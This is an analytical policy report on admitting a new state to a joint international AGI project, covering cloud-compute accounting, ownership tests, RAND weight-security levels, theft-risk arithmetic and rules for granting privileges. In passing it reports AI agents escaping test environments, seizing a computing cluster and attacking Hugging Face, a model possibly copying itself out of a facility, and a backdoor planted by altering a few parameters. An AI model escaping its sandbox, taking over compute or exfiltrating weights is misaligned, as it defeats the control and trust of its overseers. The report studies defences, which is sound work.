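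Companies can also rent compute inside a country that is likely to be a founding member. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* cites 2024 reports that ByteDance had rented advanced Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle.

Apart from Nscale's filings, most of this evidence comes from journalists, who often cite unnamed sources, and some of it concerns plans. None of it shows the table's last case, in which a government commissions a model through a foreign company. Such a contract would leave fewer public traces than a rental.

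### The new American rule on remote access

The United States now restricts some of these arrangements through the licensing rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million on the government's performance score. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed it. The planned ByteDance cluster in Malaysia would be more than a hundred times the limit.

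At the utilization assumed earlier, 758 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 38 days and 10^25 FLOP in just over a year. The limit would therefore suit an agreement that prohibits runs above 10^25 FLOP, but not the MIRI draft, which sets the threshold at 10^24.

The rule combines all three ways of assigning compute: it applies only to data centers outside the United States, traces subsidiaries to their owners, and counts the computing that customers use. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also applies it to proxy compute, such as when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a restricted company. But because the rule excludes data centers in the United States, a joint project that copied it would miss any compute the entrant rented there from American cloud providers.

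Computing that only recommends products or content to users is also exempt, if the exporter reports it. ByteDance's TikTok depends on such recommendations. Checking that the chips do nothing else would require workload tests, which are still experimental.

It is unclear whether BIS has the authority for all this. It had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to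 ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and the bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't do so before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The rule is open to comment until 19 January.

### Customer checks elsewhere

General duties to identify cloud customers have made less progress. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was not final when President Trump took office a year later and revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. A California bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough computing to train a frontier model, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

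Under its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, BIS requires applicants to list remote users located in, or with ultimate owners in, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran (Bureau of Industry and Security). A joint project could ask every large data center for a similar list.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that sells a model in the EU must notify the Commission once training passes 10^25 FLOP, wherever the chips are. The Act does not require cloud providers to check their customers, and a state that kept its model for internal use would never have to notify anyone.

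Malaysia has concentrated on the chips. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to re-export advanced American chips but not to import them, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). The planned disclosure of GPU imports and power use would help an inspector find large sites, but identifying their customers would require another rule.

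### What a cloud provider can and cannot see

A provider can ask a customer for its registration papers and the names of its owners. The provider knows who pays, and it can count chip-hours accurately because it bills for them. It can also measure power use and the volume of network traffic.

All of these have limits. The payer may be a subsidiary or a reseller, and the billing address may not indicate where the work happens. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% after American export controls began, according to a JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Network records can show that a customer moved a large file but not what was in it, and they would not have recorded the hard drives that were taken to Kuala Lumpur.

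Providers generally can't see what a customer is training if the customer rents whole servers and encrypts its data. They also can't see who gets the finished model, or what the same customer rents from competitors. This last gap weakens any reporting threshold, because a customer can split a run among providers. If providers had to report only customers using more than 10,000 chips, three providers could host the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day 10^26 FLOP run without any of them reporting it. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, the customer would need at least 29 providers, and coordinating the work across them would be slow and inefficient. The threshold should therefore be well below the size of a forbidden run, and somebody has to add up each customer's chips across the providers' reports.

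The American rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked" data centers, which pool their computing over a network. But a legal duty to count linked sites gives a provider no way to know what its customer rents from another. American banks have the same problem with cash. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to stay below that figure is a crime, but someone who uses several banks may still escape notice until an agency compares the banks' reports.

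Thresholds set as a percentage of a provider's business are even weaker. Nvidia has reportedly told customers it won't sell to companies that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. Under that limit, a provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to them, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months.

### Borrowing tests from financial regulation

Banks and sanctions authorities have long had to identify a company's beneficial owner, the person or organization that ultimately owns or controls it, but their methods can give different results. Suppose the entrant's ministry owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, which owns half of a cloud customer. Multiplying the stakes gives the ministry 12.5% of the customer, below the 25% threshold common in banking rules. The US Treasury's sanctions test instead applies a 50% threshold to each stake in the chain. All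 three stakes meet it, so the customer counts as owned by the ministry.

In September 2025, BIS adopted a similar test for companies owned by those on its restricted lists. The test adds stakes together, so two listed owners with 25% each are enough to trigger it, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025). A 49% stake would not trigger the main test, but exporters must also investigate large minority stakes and shared directors, as Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) explains. If nobody can determine a company's ownership precisely, the strictest applicable restriction applies. BIS suspended the test for a year in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

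For China, BIS still applies a headquarters test to advanced chips. Its May 2026 guidance confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license wherever it operates, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting chips, shows how much an ownership test could miss. It emerged in 2023 from the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to a New York Times investigation that Shilov describes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia denies that Megaspeed has ties to China. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found in corporate records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged computer equipment to a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba. The pledge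 dates from June 2024 and was still active in November 2026. It gives the Alibaba company a claim on the equipment if the subsidiary doesn't meet certain obligations, but it doesn't make Alibaba the owner. A short seller betting against Nvidia has alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases. The records don't show the alleged payments, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Even a perfect ownership test would not catch the imagined foreign company, because the entrant owns no part of it. The project would instead have to examine the contract to see whether the entrant paid for most of the training, specified what the model should do, or received the weights or exclusive access. Any of these could create a rebuttable presumption that the entrant is the beneficiary. Paying for a public chatbot on the same terms as everyone else would not count. Payment matters most when the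 foreign company releases the model openly, because everyone then receives the weights.

### Who would have to declare what

No single party knows enough to assign every chip correctly, so the project would need four declarations.

| Who declares | What | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Large data centers, their chips, owners and operators | Site visits, import records, power use |
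| Cloud provider | Large customers and their owners; chips and hours used; links to other sites | Bills, meters, customers' declarations |
| Customer | Everyone it trains models for; total computation across all providers; who receives the weights | Contracts, providers' declarations |
| Ultimate beneficiary, here the entrant | Foreign rentals, offshore chips and models it has commissioned | Budgets, payments, the other three declarations |

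Each large job should then appear in at least two sets of records. If a provider reports renting 80,000 chips to the laboratory and the laboratory declares 65,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 15,000. If both parties leave out the same 15,000, inspectors can detect the omission only if the host state or the chip supplier has a record of those chips.

These reports would be commercially sensitive because a competitor could use them to estimate when a company's next model would be ready. Baker and colleagues favor limiting verification to large-scale computing, which would also protect most rental customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 chips for 100 days costs nearly $5 million, so a reporting threshold of that size would exclude individuals and most small businesses. Providers wouldn't have to pass on any customer's prompts or data.

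They could also report a code instead of a company's name. Financial regulators introduced one after the 2008 crisis, the Legal Entity Identifier, which can be linked to a company's parents. An international office could add up chip-hours by code and ask for names only when a total approached the limit. Somebody would still have to check the ownership data behind the codes, and founding members may not be much help. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to it.

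### Host states outside the agreement

A host state that hasn't joined the project doesn't have to declare anything to it and may have no reason to ask who rents its data centers. On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said his government had seen no evidence of a breach of Malaysian law and so was not investigating Megaspeed's subsidiary, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. Three days later, as the scandal around Nvidia grew, his ministry announced an investigation into whether chips had left Malaysia. If the chips had stayed there and served Chinese customers, the ministry might have found nothing wrong.

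The United States gets around this by regulating the supply of chips, so a foreign data center operator that won't explain how it checks customers may lose access to them, regardless of its own government's position. Suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use could require a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Founding members that control chip supply could demand declarations for the project in the same way. They would have less influence over providers that already have enough chips or can buy them elsewhere. A host state might also forbid its companies from giving customer records to a foreign body.

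Putting the duty on the entrant may be simpler. The entrant could promise that its government and companies will rent large amounts of computing, or commission large models, only in states that accept the project's declarations. It would have to pass a law to bind its companies, and inspectors could check budgets and payments for violations. The host state would not have to agree to anything, though it might join to avoid losing customers. But if the entrant secretly paid a foreign company to train a model in a state outside the agreement, the project might have to rely on a whistleblower or an intelligence agency to find out.

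## Security standards before an entrant receives model weights

An entrant that has accounted for its computing at home and abroad might next ask for a copy of the project's model weights. If it later breaks its promises, founding members can suspend its vote, stop its chip deliveries, or cut off its access to hosted models within minutes. But they can't take back the weights, because the entrant could return every drive and still have a hidden copy.

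The entrant might misuse its copy of the weights, or someone might steal it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that anyone who holds a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behavior. Founding members would have to rely on the entrant's laws and intentions to prevent misuse, because a security standard deals mainly with theft. A thief needs only one copy, so strong security at most sites achieves little if one site is poorly secured.

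Two developers have already lost control of models after sharing them, apparently without anyone needing to break into the developers' own systems. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy appeared on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. The American research organization RAND (2024) counts at least one of these cases, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

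### Five levels, defined by the attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. It defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the attackers it should withstand. The table lists typical measures for each level, and each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Machines and networks | Staff | Supply chain |
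|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Basic security training | Check that software is reputable |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers | Regular training and drills | Review suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying hard | Insider-threat program; several people approve sensitive access | Suppliers as secure as the developer |
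| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | Occasional integrity tests | Audited hardware, strict list of permitted software |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | Supervision of everyone with physical access | Only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces others. But layers around the main copy of the weights do not protect a second copy on somebody's laptop. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a program on an employee's personal computer that was missing a fix released more than two years earlier.

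Founding members would mostly be worried about rival states, so they would presumably want SL4 or SL5, the levels on which RAND's experts disagreed most. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on the low tens. An SL5 certificate would therefore depend heavily on who wrote the test, unlike an SL2 certificate, which would reflect a fairly settled professional view.

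The levels cover only weights. In a later report, RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, which are far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Even if an entrant guarded the weights perfectly, its engineers could learn a good deal about how the project builds its models.

### What the highest level would require

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The most detailed attempt to specify it since then is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its goal is for leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within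 six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, the developer trains and runs its models on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in smaller "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must be made on encrypted drives. The rooms have no ordinary windows, shielding blocks radio signals, and two authorized people must always be present. The developer vets staff in five tiers. For the top two, it interviews candidates and their references and verifies the answers.

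The hypothetical entrant would have trouble meeting this standard in its existing data centers. Thiergart and colleagues started with construction, hardware and staffing because a developer cannot add these at short notice. Hiring more guards would not fix two other problems they report: the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks.

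The entrant might also be able to do less with the weights than it hoped. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The entrant's researchers could use a model on an isolated network, but its hospitals couldn't reach that model over the internet. A copy that served the whole country would be more useful but easier to steal.

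SL5 could also interfere with verification. The draft calls for equipment that prevents outsiders from analyzing the power line, which could also prevent an external meter from detecting training. Inspectors might have to put their meter inside the shielded area, where it would be another device that could leak secrets. The project would need to settle this before construction began.

Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also recognize that a model might try to copy itself out of the building, but this version has no measures specific to that threat. The threat is now plausible, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have already escaped from test environments. The OpenAI models also took over one of the company's computing clusters, according to IFP. IFP does not say that they took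 any weights, but a developer that temporarily loses control of a cluster cannot be very sure what data left it.

### Do the founding members meet the standard?

There is little public evidence that developers meet these standards. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, noted that developers' current security is "not publicly stated anywhere" and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Anthropic came fairly close to stating a level in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and said the new measures mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers. That is roughly SL3, and it leaves out the state attackers that founding members would fear most.

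In April 2026, American senators wrote to nine companies asking whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the letters also asked how the companies vet staff with privileged access and how many Chinese nationals have access to weights. Because the government has to ask the companies for this information, it cannot certify that their answers are correct.

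Official standards for protecting weights are still limited. IFP recommends that American defense and intelligence agencies agree with the federal AI testing center on guidelines for protecting weights, then test them in a government facility. Illinois will require large developers to safeguard weights from January 2027, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The practices that American agencies issued in October 2026 are voluntary and concern agents that defy their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

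Companies are unlikely to close the gap alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each further layer of protection costs a company much more, while most of the benefit goes to society. It also argues that only governments can implement some SL5 measures.

If founding members demanded SL5 from an entrant today, they would be demanding a level that none of them is known to have achieved. They may be right to refuse to share weights, but they should say so openly, because otherwise the entrant might spend billions on a shielded facility and still be turned away. A fairer rule would require an entrant to reach whatever level the same examiners have confirmed at the founders' own sites. This would also give the founders a reason to improve their security.

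### How a project could certify a level

Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or a site security manager approves the facility. This may be practical inside a company, but a joint project would need examiners who don't work for the site. They would first review the design, ideally before construction, to find every place where the complete weights would exist in readable form. They would then check how the site vets staff, including whether it had ever rejected anyone.

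Attack tests come next. For SL3, RAND already recommends testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the site's design and code. The project could run these tests before it sent any real weights, so a successful theft would not expose them. It could give the entrant a model-sized file of random numbers, have the entrant's staff use and guard it for a year, and pay several teams to try to steal it.

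A few failed attacks would be good evidence that the site can withstand criminals, but only modest evidence that it can withstand a leading intelligence service. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would all fail about a third of the time. The teams would also be much weaker than the 1,000 experts in the SL5 threat model.

After the transfer, the site would report every copy, every change in access and every alarm. Examiners would return at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a jump in AI hacking ability. IFP considers Claude Mythos such a jump. A site that could withstand criminal groups before they had such a model might not withstand them afterward, even if nothing at the site had changed.

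Withdrawing a certificate is a weaker penalty here than in aviation. The project could order the site to shut down and destroy its copy of the weights, which would at least remove a target for thieves if the entrant obeyed. It could also withhold the next model.

No certificate of this kind protects the weights from the government that controls the site. RAND warns that developers find it significantly harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organizations. The entrant's own security service could order staff to give it access to the weights, and staff it had vetted more thoroughly might be more likely to obey.

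### How governments share secrets

Governments face this problem when they share classified information, and they usually sign an agreement first. The recipient promises to protect the information about as well as the sender does, use it only for the agreed purpose, pass it to nobody else without permission, and report any loss. Security officials may visit to check how the recipient handles it, and NATO's security office inspects the alliance's members.

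Such agreements can lead a state to change its laws. Japan passed a secrecy law in 2013 with prison terms of up to ten years, partly so that allies would share more with it. In 2024 it added security clearances for people in private companies who handle sensitive economic information. An entrant could make similar changes before receiving any weights, and founding members could read the laws and watch how the entrant applied them.

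Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as founding members partly because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets. These arrangements are probably the closest of their kind, but they have still failed. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold secrets, including allied intelligence, to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in 2012. A closer parallel to a joint AGI project is the case of Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union. He joined the American bomb project in 1943 as part of a British team, and American officials relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted him.

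Intelligence partners can limit their losses by sharing one report at a time and withholding the most sensitive ones. Model weights are harder to share in parts, because a complete file contains all of the model's capabilities. Intelligence sharing is therefore a useful precedent for the conditions an agreement might contain, but it gives little reason to expect that the damage from a single failure would be limited.

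### What each additional copy adds

Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 2% chance of losing them to a thief in any year. This is an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one. If the sites' risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − yearly risk per site)^(sites × years)

| Sites | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |
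| 10 | 18% | 64% |

To keep the total risk at 2% a year with ten sites, each site would have to cut its risk to about 0.2%. Asking an entrant to match the founders' security would therefore not keep the total constant. Every holder, including the founders, would have to become more secure each time the project added another.

One poorly secured site can add more risk than all the others combined. If nine sites each have an annual risk of 0.5%, their combined risk is 4.4%. Adding a tenth site with an annual risk of 10% raises the total to 14%. An attacker who could choose where to strike would raise it further by concentrating on the tenth site.

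The risks are unlikely to be independent, which could raise or lower the total. Ten sites built to one standard would probably share chips and software. RAND notes that well-funded attackers look for flaws in widely used products because they can exploit them repeatedly at little extra cost, so sharing could raise the risk at each site. But for a given risk at each site, shared flaws lower the chance of at least one theft, because many of the thefts would happen together. Suppose half of each site's 2% risk comes from a flaw that would open all ten sites at once, and the other half is specific to that site. The chance of at least one theft is then about 10%, compared with 18% if the risks were independent.

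Adding holders also raises the risk of theft at each site, because more staff know the design, more couriers carry drives, and attackers have more places to practice. Suppose having ten holders raised the risk at each site from 2% to 3%. If thefts were otherwise independent, the chance of a theft from at least one site would be about 26%.

Identical copies could also weaken the limits on outgoing data. If the weights take up one terabyte and an enclave lets out 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than three years to copy out the whole file. A thief inside ten such enclaves could take a different tenth from each and finish in under four months. Lower limits would help, but 10 kilobytes a second is only about 1,700 words of English a second, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would severely harm legitimate use.

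### Access without handing over the weights

An entrant may want weights mainly to use the model, keep its requests private, or avoid being cut off. The project could meet some of these needs without sharing the weights.

| Arrangement | What the entrant gets | What still depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Use of the model, with no weights to guard | Founders can refuse requests, monitor them, or end the service |
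| Hosted copy under joint control | Use of a nearby copy, possibly with private requests | Founders can withhold their key |
| Encrypted weights divided among members | A say in when anyone may use the weights | The entrant can do nothing with its part alone |

Access through an interface adds no new site that holds the weights, so it is the safest option for founding members. Forethought would offer a cheap, restricted version even to non-members in good standing. A customer can still use a model's answers to train an imitation, so Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets to protect.

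The entrant would worry about depending on the project's interface. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators criticized "ad hoc and unpredictable" government action on access to advanced American models. They cited an order that the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June under a rarely used authority. If an American company can receive such an order unexpectedly, so can whoever runs the interface.

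A model's own refusals can be just as much of a problem. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the safety restrictions on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked some of the work. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An entrant under attack would want a similar fallback.

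A jointly controlled copy could run in the entrant's country, on chips that decrypt the weights only when both the entrant and the project supply a key. The entrant would not have to send its data abroad, and the copy could keep running if a cable were cut, provided the project's key were held on site. But as with shared control over chips in custody, the chips would have to resist tampering by the state that physically holds them. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. For now, founding members would have to trust the entrant nearly as much as if they had given it the weights. They could put the copy in a third member's territory, though it would still count as another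 site in the earlier calculation.

The entrant would also have to trust the founders, because a model can contain a hidden backdoor. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers planted one by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a cryptographic signature before relying on behavioral tests. The entrant could use a signature to confirm that its copy matched the one the founders use, but not that the founders' copy had no backdoor.

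Forethought's draft divides the encrypted weights among the nine founding members, and at least two-thirds of the members (six) must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. The main purpose is to stop the United States from taking over the project. A similar method divides only the key. For example, the key could be the height of a straight line at zero, and each member could receive a different point on the line. Any two members could then draw the line and find the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. A more complicated curve can require six points instead of two.

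If thieves had an independent 2% chance of stealing each member's part, their chance of getting six of the nine in a year would be about one in 200 million. This figure applies only to weights in storage. When the members decrypt the weights to run the model, a complete copy exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy it.

Forethought would give no parts of the decryption key to states that join later. If the project instead made the entrant a tenth holder and required seven holders to agree, the entrant could block decryption only if three others also refused. It would have a small say in whether the weights are decrypted, but it still wouldn't have its own copy of the model.

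The project could combine an interface with a jointly controlled copy as a backup. If the founders ended the service, the backup would keep running for a year unless an independent arbiter found that the entrant had broken the agreement. That year would give the entrant time to find another supplier or rebuild some of its own capacity. The founders would have to give up the ability to cut off a member overnight because of a political quarrel.

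## Expert judgements of readiness and the order of privileges

A backup copy would protect an entrant from suddenly losing access, but founding members still have to decide when to grant access. That decision depends partly on when verification will work. Nobody has measured this, and the published estimates are judgements, mostly by people who work on verification or favor agreements that would need it.

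### When verification might work

Jeremie and Edouard Harris are among the skeptics. Their company, Gladstone AI, published the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk, and they have since interviewed arms-control negotiators. In autumn 2026 Jeremie Harris told Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped developing AI. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could already make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide by working alongside a laboratory's staff, questioning them and examining the hardware by hand.

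| Who, and when | Judgement | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Rules for data-center computing could be verifiable "within a few years" | Serious effort, new devices in data centers, and a center that both sides have verified |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Possible eventually, after significant research progress | Rules cover only work on thousands of high-end chips |
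| Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, 2026 | One or two years of development | The United States and China want a deal |
| Gladstone AI's founders, autumn 2026 | Not possible with confidence today | The aim is to confirm that China has stopped |
| Shih and colleagues, November 2026 | Maturity varies by mechanism; no date | Both countries accept the arrangements, and officials and companies help test them |
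| AI Frontiers | Possible now | Governments let inspectors into laboratories and data centers |

Much of the gap between "now" and "a few years" comes from different assumptions about what governments would let inspectors see. The scheme that Harack and colleagues propose has to work even in military and intelligence data centers, many of which would never let a foreign inspector walk around asking questions, so it needs devices that nobody has built yet. AI Frontiers gives an earlier date because it assumes that inspectors would be let in.

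Harack and colleagues' ratings allow for five years of serious effort, but joint detection of AI emergencies still gets only a "maybe". Not all of the report's many authors endorse every claim in it.

Those five years count from the start of a serious effort, which may have barely begun. In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that the United States set up a consortium to prototype verification tools, shared hardware for testing them, and one fully verifiable data center. Plan A's estimate of one or two years looks optimistic for the same reason.

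*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* offers a judgement that engineers could test. It names three safeguards for data centers that are only allowed to run finished models. Any one of them would convince the author that hidden training there would be much slower. Chips could prove what more than 95% of their computation was used for, inspectors could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or inspectors could recompute outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01% of capacity for hidden messages. The author knows of no prototype that reaches any of these levels.

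### Which disagreements are about technology

These disagreements can be sorted by whether demonstrating a reliable inspection system would resolve them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Such a demonstration would refute his claim about verification. But Sacks also said that China had already rejected a slowdown, and an inspection system would not change China's position.

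Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies think rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off, and that policymakers seem to agree. Their reluctance to accept a slowdown therefore seems to have little to do with inspections, since they would have little reason to accept one even if they could verify American compliance perfectly. Americans may be more willing, since 64% think AI is developing too fast, according to an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026).

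The Harris brothers' main objection to a treaty is also political, because the Senate would have to ratify it. They expect Washington and Beijing to negotiate only after an AI incident that kills many people. Founding members might avoid the Senate's two-thirds requirement by choosing another legal form. The United States did this in 1972, when simple majorities in both houses of Congress approved a five-year limit on Soviet and American missiles. The founding members would still need enough support to keep the project going after an election.

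Some advocates of verification seem to give technology too much credit for political agreements. Center for Humane Technology argues that nuclear non-proliferation happened largely because of technology, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also credits verification with making nuclear cooperation possible. But better seismographs might not have settled the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections, recounted in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, because the dispute was about how much doubt each government would accept.

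Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises designers of AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking and to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. A joint project that assumed the worst case would never admit anyone, because some way of cheating is always possible. The project therefore needs a way to decide how much risk each privilege is worth.

### A rule for granting privileges

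Suppose a privilege would bring the project a benefit B, perhaps because it persuades the entrant to keep its frontier program closed. The entrant might abuse the privilege, with probability q. If it does, inspectors have a probability d of catching it in time to prevent the harm, and if they fail, the members lose L. The expected loss is the chance of abuse, times the chance of missing it, times the size of the loss. Granting the privilege is worthwhile if

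B > q(1 − d)L

which is the same as

d > 1 − B/(qL)

Suppose a privilege has a benefit of 1 and a 5% chance of abuse, which would cause a loss of 100. The expected loss without inspectors is 5, so they would have to catch more than 80% of abuse in time to bring it below the benefit. If the loss were 10, the expected loss without inspectors would be 0.5, and the project could grant the privilege without verification.

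The table gives the detection rate that inspectors would have to exceed, with the benefit still set at 1.

| Chance of abuse | Loss of 10 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None needed | 0% | 90% |
| 5% | None needed | 80% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |

The experts' disagreement about readiness affects only some decisions about privileges. Suppose an optimist thinks inspectors would catch 85% of abuse and a pessimist thinks they would catch 40%. For an entrant with a 5% chance of abuse, both would grant the privilege that risks a loss of 10 and refuse the one that risks a loss of 1,000. They would disagree only about a third privilege, whose potential loss lies between those two.

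Engineers can estimate only d by experiment. The other three numbers depend on what founding members think of the entrant, what they want from it, and how dangerous they think the AI is. Two founders could accept the same test results and still vote differently because one thinks the loss would be ten times larger than the other does.

The words "in time" matter most for weights, because nobody can recall a secret copy and d is therefore close to zero. A privilege with a loss of 100 would then require less than a 1% chance of abuse. Even if the entrant were perfectly honest, the 2% yearly risk of theft per site assumed earlier would produce an expected loss of 2 in the first year, twice the benefit.

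Members can also misjudge the risk if they apply the rule to one privilege at a time. Suppose three privileges each have a benefit of 1 and a loss of 15. At a 5% chance of abuse, each passes the rule even without inspectors, since its expected loss is 0.75. But a state that meant to cheat would use them together. If extra chips and a researcher trained at the project made a secret program much more likely to succeed, the combined loss might be 100. The expected loss would then be 5 against a total benefit of 3, so the project would need to catch more than 40% of abuse.

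Another problem is that B is largest for the states that could do the most damage outside the project. The imagined entrant, with 500,000 chips and a frontier program to close, has more to offer than a peaceful country with neither, so the rule would give it easier terms. Other states might then build up their own programs before applying. Founding members could reduce this incentive by counting only the chips a state had on a fixed date.

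### What each privilege requires

The feasibility column below is another judgement. A research post means a place for the entrant's scientists in the project's own laboratory.

| Privilege | Evidence required | Feasible today? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface access | Identified users, request logs, an enforceable law against misuse | Yes | Within minutes, except for answers already received |
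| Chip purchases | A chip register, site visits, declarations of who rents the chips | Mostly, at declared sites; hidden sites are harder | Future deliveries, yes; delivered chips, only with the entrant's help or working locks |
| Votes | A record of compliance and a regulator that enforces the rules | Mostly, though a hidden program could spoil the record | The vote, yes; decisions already carried out, perhaps not |
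| Research posts | Vetting, limits on what each researcher can see, a closed or restricted national program | Partly, because nobody can track what researchers remember | The post, yes; the knowledge, no |
| Weights | All of the above, workload checks, and security certified to the founders' level | No | No |

Interface access should come first. Chip purchases could follow in batches, so that inspectors can see what happened to one batch before the next ships. A small batch may also be too small for a forbidden run. Without these two effects, splitting an order would not reduce the risk, since a batch a tenth the size brings roughly a tenth of both the benefit and the loss.

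Entrants could get voting rights earlier than the prestige of those rights suggests. Under Forethought's draft, founding members hold 67% of the equity, so an entrant could hardly outvote them and giving it a vote would risk little. The vote would also give the entrant little influence, so it might reasonably ask for a stronger say on a few matters, such as changes to its own inspection terms.

Better verification will help least with granting research posts and sharing weights. Harack and colleagues note that agreements to transfer knowledge or resources depend mainly on whether the recipient can show that it won't use them against the sender. They expect only marginal improvement in verifying this in the next few years. Founding members could therefore have good reason to withhold the weights even with excellent meters in every declared data center.

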